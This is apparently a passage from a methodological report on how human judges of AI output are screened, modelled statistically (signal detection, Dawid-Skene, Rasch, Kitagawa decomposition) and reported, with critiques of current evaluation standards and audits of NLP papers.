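A test on labelled texts measures the skill that a detection study needs, if the test is long enough. Suppose a fifth of applicants can identify 90 per cent of texts correctly and the rest are guessing. If the evaluator requires at least four correct answers out of five, 92 per cent of the skilled applicants will pass, but so will 19 per cent of the guessers. Because guessers outnumber skilled applicants four to one, they will make up 45 per cent of the panel. If the evaluator requires at least 16 out of 20 instead, 96 per cent of the skilled applicants will pass and guessers will make up about 2 per cent of the panel.

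The screening test needs human texts as well as AI ones, or a judge who always answers "AI" will get a perfect score. It also needs recent texts of the kind being judged. The copy editor in Russell and colleagues' study would have passed a test on GPT-4o's articles and then missed nearly all of o1-pro's. The evaluator should leave the screening texts out of the final score, since some people pass partly by luck.

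Preference studies have no correct answers to test judges on, but evaluators can plant errors in the responses being judged. For example, a doctor who rates medical advice should notice a dose that is ten times too high. Evaluators can use these errors to test whether judges know the subject well enough to spot mistakes, but not whether their taste in prose matches anyone else's.

### Knowledge and attitude

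A judge's dislike of AI can be mistaken for expertise. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 Americans to check greenhouse-gas figures from company reports. Each screen showed a table and a figure supposedly extracted by an AI, which participants marked as correct or incorrect. The researchers had actually prepared the figures themselves. A week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had answered questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with more negative attitudes were more accurate, even after the researchers allowed for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task.

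The sceptics caught more of the wrong figures, but they also rejected more of the right ones, as people do when their criterion shifts. The mix of items favoured them, because four of the seven figures that counted towards the score were wrong. Suppose suspicion makes people reject 10 per cent more of the wrong figures and 10 per cent more of the right ones. Their accuracy changes by

(4 × 10 − 3 × 10)/7 = +1.4 points,

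although they are no better at telling right from wrong. If only one of the seven figures had been wrong, the same suspicion would have cost them 7.1 points. Beck and colleagues did not calculate d', so the sceptics may have been more perceptive, more suspicious, or both.

Although participants were suspicious, they caught only 31 per cent of the harder errors, which required understanding the rules for counting emissions, compared with 82 per cent of those that looked like typing mistakes, such as swapped digits.

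The sceptics may also have known more about AI, but Beck and colleagues did not test this. In most of Tully and colleagues' studies, people with lower quiz scores were keener to use AI. Among 234 undergraduates, for example, those with lower scores were more willing to let a chatbot write their assignments. Tully and colleagues suggest that AI seems more magical to people who don't understand how it works. But for tasks that seem to need only logic or calculation, better-informed people were more willing to use AI. They also considered AI more capable and feared it less, so knowledge does not simply make people hostile to it.

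Researchers who measure only judges' attitude or only their knowledge can therefore attribute the effect of the unmeasured factor to the measured one. They could separate the two effects by recording both factors and calculating sensitivity (d') and criterion for each group of judges. If attitude affects only suspicion, judges with equal knowledge but different attitudes should have the same d' and different criteria.

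### Estimating error rates without an answer key

Sometimes nobody knows the right answers, as when several people decide whether a chatbot's reply is harmful. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating each judge's error rates using only the pattern of agreement among the judges. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends this method when judges often disagree, among other cases.

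The method assumes that each reply has a true but hidden class, harmful or harmless. Judge *j* has a true positive rate *H*ⱼ and a false positive rate *F*ⱼ, with "harmful" as the answer to detect. If a share π of all replies are harmful, the odds that a particular reply is harmful are

π/(1 − π) × (one factor for each judge).

The factor is *H*ⱼ/*F*ⱼ for a judge who answered "harmful" and (1 − *H*ⱼ)/(1 − *F*ⱼ) for a judge who answered "harmless". A computer usually starts by treating the majority vote on each reply as correct and calculating each judge's rates from those votes. It then uses the rates to calculate new odds for each reply, uses the odds to update π and the rates, and repeats these steps until the numbers barely change.

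Suppose half of all replies are harmful. A skilled judge (*H* = 90 per cent, *F* = 5 per cent) calls a reply harmful, and three weak judges (*H* = 55 per cent, *F* = 45 per cent) call it harmless. The odds that the reply is harmful are 18 × 0.82³, or about 10 to 1 (a probability of 91 per cent), even though a majority vote would call it harmless.

The method needs at least three judges to rate the same items. Two judges produce only three independent frequencies (both say harmful, only the first does, only the second does), but there are five unknowns (π and two rates for each judge). Three judges produce seven frequencies for seven unknowns. In one case with only two judges, both language models, *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used 400 human-labelled items to anchor the estimates. Each judge must also rate enough items for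 the rate estimates to be reliable.

A more serious weakness is that the method assumes judges' mistakes are unrelated. The Finnish interrogators who took colloquial language as a sign of a human were mostly wrong in the same way. If the method relied only on such judges, it would treat their agreement as accuracy and give low ratings to the few who were right. A few items with known answers would expose the problem. The method also cannot help where judges hold different standards and there is no true class, as with the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study.

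### Judge ability and item difficulty

Dawid and Skene's method treats all items of a class as equally hard. The Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, gives each judge an ability θ and each item a difficulty *b*. The probability that the judge gets the item right is

1/(1 + e^−(θ − *b*)).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a judge and an item in place of two AI models. A judge with an ability of 1 has a 73 per cent chance of being right on an item of difficulty 0 and a 50 per cent chance on an item of difficulty 1.

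A judge who guesses between two answers is right about half the time, so researchers may set the formula's minimum probability of a correct answer at 50 per cent. The formula then doesn't fit judges who do worse than chance, as Jones and Bergen's interrogators did when the AI played a persona.

To use the model in this form, researchers need items with known answers. A version for ratings replaces the judge's ability with their severity. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, applied it to social media comments that people had rated on ten questions about hatefulness. The log-odds that a rater gives the higher of two neighbouring ratings are

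hatefulness of the comment − difficulty of the question − severity of the rater − threshold for that step.

Raters can score different sets of comments, but the sets must overlap enough to connect the raters. Otherwise, when one rater gives lower scores, the model can't separate the effect of a stricter rater from that of milder comments.

Correcting for severity works when a rater is equally strict about everything. Sachdeva and Boudol also compared nine language models with a scale based on human ratings, and allowed each model's severity to differ from question to question. The difference was significant in 30 of the 90 combinations of model and question. The models called comments hateful too readily on the general question about hate speech but were mostly too reluctant on the questions about violence and genocide, so a single correction for each rater would hide both errors.

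### Reweighting to a target population

Once evaluators have each group's score, they can estimate the score a different pool would have given by averaging the group scores, weighted by each group's share of the target population instead of its share of the study's pool. If novices detect 55 per cent of AI texts and experts detect 95 per cent, a population with 5 per cent experts would detect 57 per cent, whatever the mix of judges in the study.

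Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) used this approach in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* for HUMAINE, a ranking of 28 models by 23,404 people in Britain and the United States. They estimated how much each group's preferences differed from the average, and weighted those differences by the group's share in the census. Rankings varied most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political ones. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans under 35 and fifth among those aged 55 and over.

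HUMAINE's weights account for age, ethnicity and politics, but not LLM familiarity. Age may partly capture familiarity, since younger people use chatbots more, but a retired programmer and a person of the same age who has never used a chatbot get the same weight. Correcting for familiarity directly would be harder because no census measures it, and surveys such as Pew's count only how many people use chatbots.

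Weights can also give a few people great influence. If experts make up 5 per cent of the pool and 40 per cent of the target population, each expert's verdict counts nearly 13 times as much as a novice's. The adjusted score then depends on whether those few experts resemble experts in general. Reweighting cannot correct for a group that is missing from the pool. It works better for average scores than for red teaming, where one skilled tester can determine the result.

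### Splitting a change into model and pool parts

Evaluators can use the same group scores to find out why a score changed from one year to the next. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published the standard method for this in 1955. In an invented example, evaluators run a detection test in two successive years.

| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Novices: AI texts detected | 55% | 50% |
| Experts: AI texts detected | 95% | 85% |
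| Experts' share of the pool | 20% | 60% |
| Whole pool: AI texts detected | 63% | 71% |

The overall detection rate rose by 8 points, although both groups found the new AI texts harder. The Kitagawa decomposition divides the change into two sums:

change = sum of (average share × change in rate) + sum of (average rate × change in share).

Each average is over the two years. Novices' average share is 60 per cent and experts' is 40 per cent, so the first sum, the model part, is

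0.6 × (−5) + 0.4 × (−10) = −7 points.

The groups' average rates are 52.5 and 90 per cent, so the second sum, the pool part, is

52.5 × (−0.4) + 90 × 0.4 = +15 points.

The part due to the pool of judges is the composition effect. Someone who saw only the totals would conclude that AI text had become easier to detect, when it had become harder.

Averaging the two years is a convention. With year one's shares, the model part would be −6 and the pool part +14, and with year two's shares, −8 and +16. The signs are the same either way, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the choice. The name "model part" is also a simplification, because that part includes every change within the groups, including any caused by different human texts or less attentive experts.

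The result depends heavily on sorting the judges correctly. Suppose the evaluators use a questionnaire that misclassifies a quarter of the experts as novices and a quarter of the novices as experts. The supposed experts would then detect 72 per cent in year one and 79 per cent in year two, and the supposed novices 58 and 62 per cent. Both groups would seem to have improved, because each contains more real experts in the second year. The decomposition would attribute about +5 points to the model and +3 to the pool, and the evaluators would wrongly report that AI text had become easier to detect.

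### Anchor items and reference systems

Evaluators can also compare pools of judges by giving them some items in common, called anchors. Suppose judges look for planted factual errors. Last year's pool found 50 per cent of the errors in the anchor texts, and this year's pool finds 73 per cent. If the judges within each pool are about equally able, this year's pool is one unit higher on the Rasch model's ability scale. If this year's pool then finds 50 per cent of the errors in a new model's texts, last year's pool would probably have found only 27 per cent.

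This comparison requires shared items. Adding the same amount to every judge's ability and every item's difficulty leaves θ − *b* unchanged, so a high score could come from able judges or easy texts. Rankings have the same problem. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) reanalysed HUMAINE's votes and kept only 15 of 33 models so that the comparisons within each group were sufficiently connected. Pools without common items are still comparable if researchers randomly assign people from one population to them, but this is impossible for pools recruited years apart.

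If the answers to anchor items leak, later judges will seem more able than they are. Anchors written by GPT-4o may also overstate judges' skill with its successors, because judges can learn one model's habits without getting better at recognising newer models. Using anchors from several models and kinds of writing reduces this second risk.

Relying on a single anchor is risky. Sachdeva and Boudol matched a scale based on human ratings to one based on language models' ratings by lining up one question, about sentiment. The questions on violence and genocide were further apart on the models' scale, so lining up one of those instead would have shifted everything else. The human scale had a broader basis, with 70 reference comments that each received more than 200 ratings.

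A fixed reference system serves the same purpose as anchors but produces new material each time, so there are no answers to leak. The correction for harsher voting on Chatbot Arena used frozen models this way. But a company can withdraw its model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5, so a downloadable model is safer.

### Automated judges as a constant instrument

Evaluators can avoid changes in the pool of judges entirely by having software judge the texts. A saved program gains no experience from year to year, and it can judge old and new texts on the same day. But the result depends on the program they choose. The table gives the results of several automated judges on the Inverse Turing Bench, Hager and colleagues' set of 557 pairs of Turing-test conversations.

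| Judge | Pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 40% |
| GPT-4 | 48% |
| GPT-5.1 | 68% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% |
| GPTZero | 89% |
| Original human interrogators | 55% |

With GPT-4 as the fixed judge, the AI witnesses would have seemed indistinguishable from people. With GPTZero, they would have seemed easy to identify. (Where Hager and colleagues tested several settings, the table gives the best result.)

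GPTZero, the best automated judge, was right in only 59 per cent of the pairs with ELIZA, a program from the 1960s. Its verdicts made ELIZA the most human-like witness. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 identified ELIZA every time but were weaker on personas. An automated judge's errors therefore stay constant only as long as it judges the same kind of system.

Developers also replace their models, and a newer judge gives different results for the same texts. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) compared 72 language models as judges of the same 860 documents. GPT-4o, from 2024, identified who had written the prose with 55 per cent accuracy, GPT-5.2 with 75 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 with 94 per cent. A team that always used the latest model would have reported that AI writing was becoming much easier to detect, even though the texts were the same.

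Keeping an old judge also has a drawback. Hager and colleagues note that their best judges came out after the AI witnesses and may have seen those systems' output in training. A judge that stays fixed while new systems appear will lose this advantage. The loss may be small for strong judges. Desai and colleagues tested judges on 200 stories that appeared after the judges' training data ended, and found that accuracy was at most 3.4 points lower than on older fiction. But that test covered a period of months, and a fixed judge might have to last for years.

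Automated judges can also respond to irrelevant details. When Desai and colleagues changed every year mentioned in 190 documents to 2026, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash changed 30 of its verdicts about who had come up with the ideas. Three stronger models changed at most four each, no more than when they judged the same documents twice. In Sachdeva and Boudol's study, reversing the order of the questions nearly halved one model's odds of giving a higher rating. More capable models also tended to be less ready to call comments hateful (a correlation of 0.52 across 33 models), so upgrading the judge could change its strictness as well as its accuracy.

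If evaluators know a judge's error rates, they can correct for them. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds true and false positive rates into its estimates. In the simplest version of this idea, a judge calls a share *q* of replies harmful, and the true share is

(*q* − *F*)/(*H* − *F*).

If a judge with a hit rate (*H*) of 80 per cent and a false-alarm rate (*F*) of 5 per cent flags 12 per cent of replies, about 9 per cent should have been flagged. Before replacing a judge, evaluators can measure the old and new judges' rates on the same labelled replies and use them to correct each judge's results. The rates apply only to material similar to those replies, as GPTZero's trouble with ELIZA shows.

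An automated judge can't replace human judges in measuring what people notice. GPT-5 was better than human judges at identifying answers by its own generation of models, so its verdicts would have been a poor estimate of theirs. It can be more useful alongside them. If people's accuracy falls from 70 to 60 per cent while a fixed program's stays at 90, the new texts still contain the clues that the program uses. The fall is then more likely to come from a loss of the clues that people rely on, or from a change in who was judging.

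## Reporting and interpreting a human-judged result

A human-judged score is evidence about how a system affects people like the judges. Evaluators should therefore decide whose judgments their claim is about before they recruit anyone, because no later adjustment can make up for a group missing from the pool.

### Whose verdict the claim is about

Suppose 200 online workers read letters by a customer-service program and judge that a person wrote half of them. The company might say that its customers won't notice that a program wrote the letters, that nobody can tell them from human ones, or that they are as good as a trained agent's. Each claim concerns a different group of people, and the online workers resemble the customers at most.

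| Claim | Whose verdicts it needs |
|---|---|
| The public will take this for human work | People like those who will come across it |
| Nobody can tell this from human work | The best judges available, with plenty of time |
| This meets a professional standard | Specialists who do such work or rely on it |
| This system resists misuse | Testers at least as able as the likely attackers |
| This will still pass in five years | Later judges, reading the same saved texts |

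The first claim depends on the test conditions as well as on who the judges are. Participants in a detection study know that some of the texts come from a machine, but a customer opening a letter hasn't been told this. Even a perfectly representative sample will therefore probably notice more than customers would.

A pool of ordinary readers can't establish that nobody can tell the difference, because that claim also covers editors who work on AI drafts every day. The best judges' score shows how much people can currently detect, but it may rise when better judges are tested, and it is weak evidence of what the public notices.

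NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, says that assessing whether a system can do specialised tasks at a professional level "requires domain-specific expertise". But the work may also affect people who aren't specialists. A nurse can tell whether a discharge letter gives the right dose, but only the patient knows whether it made sense to them. In its ARIA 0.1 pilot evaluation, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) collected both expert annotators' judgements and the perceptions of the people who tested the systems. When two such groups disagree, a report should give both results.

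Evaluators of misuse risk have to decide which attackers they are worried about. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI systems' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state the type of attacker a test concerns. Its example is a small group with no more than an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000. This describes the attackers' knowledge of biology and their budget, but not their skill at getting around a chatbot's safeguards. A beginner in biology may have years of practice at getting around safeguards, and a test with biology students who had never attacked a model would miss the danger from such a person.

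Until the same texts have been tested on later readers, a claim that a system passes for human should state when the judging took place. An article published now will still be online in 2031, when readers may know its model's habits well or may have forgotten them. Evaluators can save today's texts and show them to later judges. The judgments of today's most experienced readers suggest what others could learn to notice, but not how many will learn it.

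A score can also describe either the pool of judges or the wider population they came from. NIST's guidance on statistics for AI evaluations, AI 800-3, distinguishes a model's accuracy on one fixed set of questions from its accuracy across all similar questions. The same distinction applies to judges. If 200 people were right 54 per cent of the time, applying that figure to the public makes it an estimate, which depends on how the evaluators found the 200.

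### What existing standards ask about judges

*The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (Shimorina and Belz, 2021) presents a form on which researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of software that handles human language, record how they ran an evaluation. They report how many judges took part, how they recruited and trained the judges, and whether any of the researchers judged too. The form has a box for "experts", meaning domain experts, such as nurses who evaluate a program that writes intensive-care reports.

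The form came out more than a year before ChatGPT and, unsurprisingly, does not mention experience with language models. It does have a free-text question about any other known characteristics of the judges and the number of people in each subgroup. Researchers who had measured LLM familiarity could record it there, but the form would not prompt them to measure it. Version 3.0 has a separate question on domain expertise.

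STREAM also focuses on domain expertise. When people grade a model's answers, the developer must state their qualifications, such as a doctorate in microbiology, and any institution they belong to. To comply fully, the developer must also give the number of graders, how it recruited them and any training they had. Similar rules cover human baselines, the scores of people who take the same test as the model. For a baseline of non-experts, the developer must describe their qualifications, domain knowledge or "other task-relevant characteristics". These could include familiarity with LLMs, but the standard doesn't name it.

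Knowledge of virology is surely more important than familiarity with LLMs for marking a virology protocol, but that familiarity could still affect the marks. STREAM covers whether the graders knew if an answer came from a model or a person, and a grader who recognises a chatbot's style may know without being told.

STREAM covers benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions), not red teaming. But it asks developers how hard they tried to get around a model's safeguards during a test, and suggests time spent as a measure. Its example of a good answer mentions an internal team that spent 240 person-hours over six weeks, but doesn't describe the team's experience. As with the AI Security Institute's expert hours, the figure means little unless readers know how skilled the team was.

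McCaslin and colleagues cite a complaint by Wei and colleagues, in work on human baselines published the same year, that some developers describe a model as "above human average" without making clear how expert the humans were. They also cite that work's advice to set the number of participants with a power calculation, which estimates how many people a study needs to detect a difference of a given size.

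The European Commission says the safety and security chapter of its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, these providers must have independent external evaluators test their models. A provider is exempt if it can show that its model is as safe as one that already complies, or if it cannot appoint a suitably qualified evaluator. These rules concern whoever runs the evaluation. A well-qualified evaluator may still collect its verdicts from inexperienced judges, so readers also need to know about the judges.

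NIST's guide to good practice, AI 800-2, does not cover choosing judges because NIST limited it to automated benchmarks. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting evaluations, includes an explanation of judges' training and quality control. That would tell readers how much practice judges had at the task, but not how familiar they were with LLMs.

### How often researchers report who judged

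Many papers omit even the basic facts that these standards request. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, read 284 NLP papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people evaluated longer texts written by language models. They looked for 20 facts about each evaluation and counted a fact as reported if the paper gave any information about it. The median paper reported seven. Of the 284 papers, 23 per cent did not give the number of judges, 29 per cent gave no information about the judges' backgrounds, and 65 per cent did not name a recruitment platform. Half of the papers that described their judges called them domain experts, and Mei and colleagues accepted that description without checking it.

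Where papers gave the number of judges, the median was three. None of the 284 used a power calculation to choose its sample size.

Reporting of expertise looks better in a larger audit. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. The tasks include both data labelling and model evaluation. The papers reported judges' expertise for 86.5 per cent of tasks, but their training for only 18.7 per cent and their language proficiency for 24.0 per cent. The 21 attributes in the audit's scoring scheme don't include LLM familiarity, so the audit cannot show how often papers report it.

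The figure for expertise may be less reassuring than it looks. When people coded a sample of the papers by hand, they agreed less about expertise than about plainly stated facts such as pay, because many papers described expertise vaguely. Kunilovskaya and colleagues also chose papers whose titles or abstracts mention human judgement or labelling, and warn that such papers may describe their judges better than most. This may partly explain why they found a recruitment strategy for 90.4 per cent of tasks, while most papers in Mei and colleagues' audit named no platform. A paper can also describe how it recruited its judges without naming a platform.

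Throughout the period, papers described model evaluations in less detail than dataset creation. In 2022, the field's main conferences introduced a checklist of questions for researchers about their data, annotation and ethics. Reporting was already improving and continued to improve afterwards, but more slowly. The checklist's introduction did not bring a clear jump, though Kunilovskaya and colleagues can't tell what would have happened without it.

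AI developers' own reports have gaps too. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares reports on three models from spring 2025 with STREAM, which came out later. For 16 of STREAM's 23 criteria, at least one report complied at least partly. No report complied with the other seven, even partly. The three reports were chosen partly because they were unusually detailed, so others from that time were probably worse.

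Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, compared the model with earlier Gemini models but not with people. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications. The model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test. The original chart showed that Gemini had improved, but not that it had reached the level of experts.

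### A minimal report

The list below combines these standards' questions about judges with precautions suggested by the experiments on readers, voters and testers. No single standard contains the whole list.

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Recruitment | The intended judges, where the actual ones came from, their pay and any exclusions |
| Dates | When the judges gave their verdicts, and on which model version |
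| Measured familiarity | Scores on a short test with labelled texts, and what the judges use chatbots for |
| Results by group | Each group's size and score, with a confidence interval |
| Best-judge performance | The top judges' score on items that played no part in choosing them |
| Anchor items | Results on a few items that other pools have also judged |
| Judge-level data | Every verdict, with an anonymous number for the judge |

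Confidence intervals should depend mainly on the number of judges. Twenty people giving 20 verdicts each produce 400 verdicts, but these contain less information about people in general than one verdict from each of 400 different people would. A simple solution is to calculate one score per judge, then the margin of error from the spread of those scores.

Evaluators must score the best judges again on new items, because some of them will have ranked highest partly by luck. They also need to adapt other parts of the report to the type of test. Preference votes have no correct answers, so there is no best judge, and evaluators can report specialists' choices separately instead. In red teaming, the results for each group of testers should include how many succeeded and how long they took, and an older frozen model can serve as the anchor.

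Judge-level data let other people ask questions that the evaluators didn't think of. If researchers later find, for instance, that experience editing AI drafts matters more than experience chatting with AI, they could regroup the judges without repeating the study.

### One invented result, reported twice

Suppose a team announces the following result.

> Readers can barely tell Model X's news articles from a journalist's. Two hundred people picked out the AI article in 54 per cent of pairs, when guessing would give 50.

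With the minimal report, the same study would read like this.

> In March 2026, 200 adults from an American online panel each tried to pick out the AI article in 20 pairs. They were right 54 per cent of the time. The 20 who had passed an earlier test, by correctly labelling at least 16 of 20 texts, were right 85 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 80 to 90), and the other 180 were right 50.5 per cent (49 to 52). The five people who did best on the first ten pairs gave 47 correct verdicts out of 50 on the rest. On ten pairs of older articles, the panel scored 60 per cent, the same as last year's panel. All verdicts are available with anonymous judge numbers.

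The average is still 54 per cent, but the second version supports more definite conclusions. Most of these readers could not find the AI article even with a warning and a human article beside it, so Model X could probably deceive many people like them. Its articles can still be distinguished from a journalist's, because five readers identified nearly all of them. Nobody checked the articles' accuracy, so the study does not show whether they are good journalism.

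The anchor items help with comparisons over time. If last year's panel scored 61 per cent on articles by Model X's predecessor, this year's fall to 54 per cent is more likely to come from the articles than from a less able panel, since the two panels did equally well on the older anchor pairs.

Readers can also use the group scores to estimate the score for a different pool of judges, which they could not do from the first version. In a newsroom where half the staff could pass the labelling test, for example, the expected score would be about 68 per cent, provided that the staff in each group resemble the panel members in that group.

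### Objections to reporting by group

Detailed reporting takes time. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet* (2022), which describes an earlier version of the form, calls the work of completing it "substantial". Belz and Thomson say in *HEDS 3.0* (2024) that the work shrinks with each use and that the gains in rigour and repeatability far outweigh it, but they give no measurements of either. A useful report can still be short. Mei and colleagues fit most of the essential details of their study into one paragraph.

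Measuring judges' familiarity takes time and money. If judges need 30 seconds per text and earn $12 an hour, a 20-text test costs $2 per judge, or $400 for a pool of 200. Most research teams could afford that. The delay may be harder to accept for a developer that tests a new version every few days. Mei and colleagues accept that such a developer may reasonably put speed first, but say it should disclose the trade-off.

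Privacy is a stronger objection to releasing data about individual judges. Kunilovskaya and colleagues warn that calls for more information should not lead researchers to collect sensitive personal details unnecessarily. How often someone edits AI text is less sensitive than their politics or ethnicity, and broad categories are enough for most purposes. Removing names may protect 200 members of an online panel, but colleagues could easily recognise one of five virologists from their field and years of experience. STREAM lets developers leave out details that would identify a grader, and show hazardous material to an independent body that then vouches for it in the published report. Independent review of this kind could also work for the records of a small expert panel.

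Statisticians have good reason to distrust results for small subgroups. If a team divides its judges in ten unrelated ways and none of the divisions matters, it has a 40 per cent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of finding at least one "significant" difference. The remedy is to choose one or two groups in advance and label any others as exploratory. Belz and Thomson recommend completing their datasheet before the experiment as part of a public plan, which would put that choice on record.

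Small groups also produce imprecise scores. If judges' scores typically vary by 10 points around their group's average, the margin of error on that average is about 5 points either way with 20 judges, 7 with 10 and 25 with 3. An evaluation with three judges, the median in Mei and colleagues' audit, therefore can't support a comparison of groups, but evaluators can still report each judge's score and background. In larger studies, evaluators should test the difference between groups directly. A significant result in one group but not the other doesn't show that the groups differ, because the second group may just be smaller.

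A team can publish an overall score without breaking it down by expertise if its claim is about the average person and its judges are a random sample of the public. Such a sample already contains experienced and inexperienced judges in the right proportions. Few teams have one, however, since visitors to a voting website and members of an online panel choose to take part.

Even a perfect sample describes the public only at the time of the study. In the invented example, if the share of people who could pass the labelling test rose from 10 to 30 per cent, the average would rise from 54 to about 61 per cent with the same articles. Nobody could predict that rise from the original average alone.
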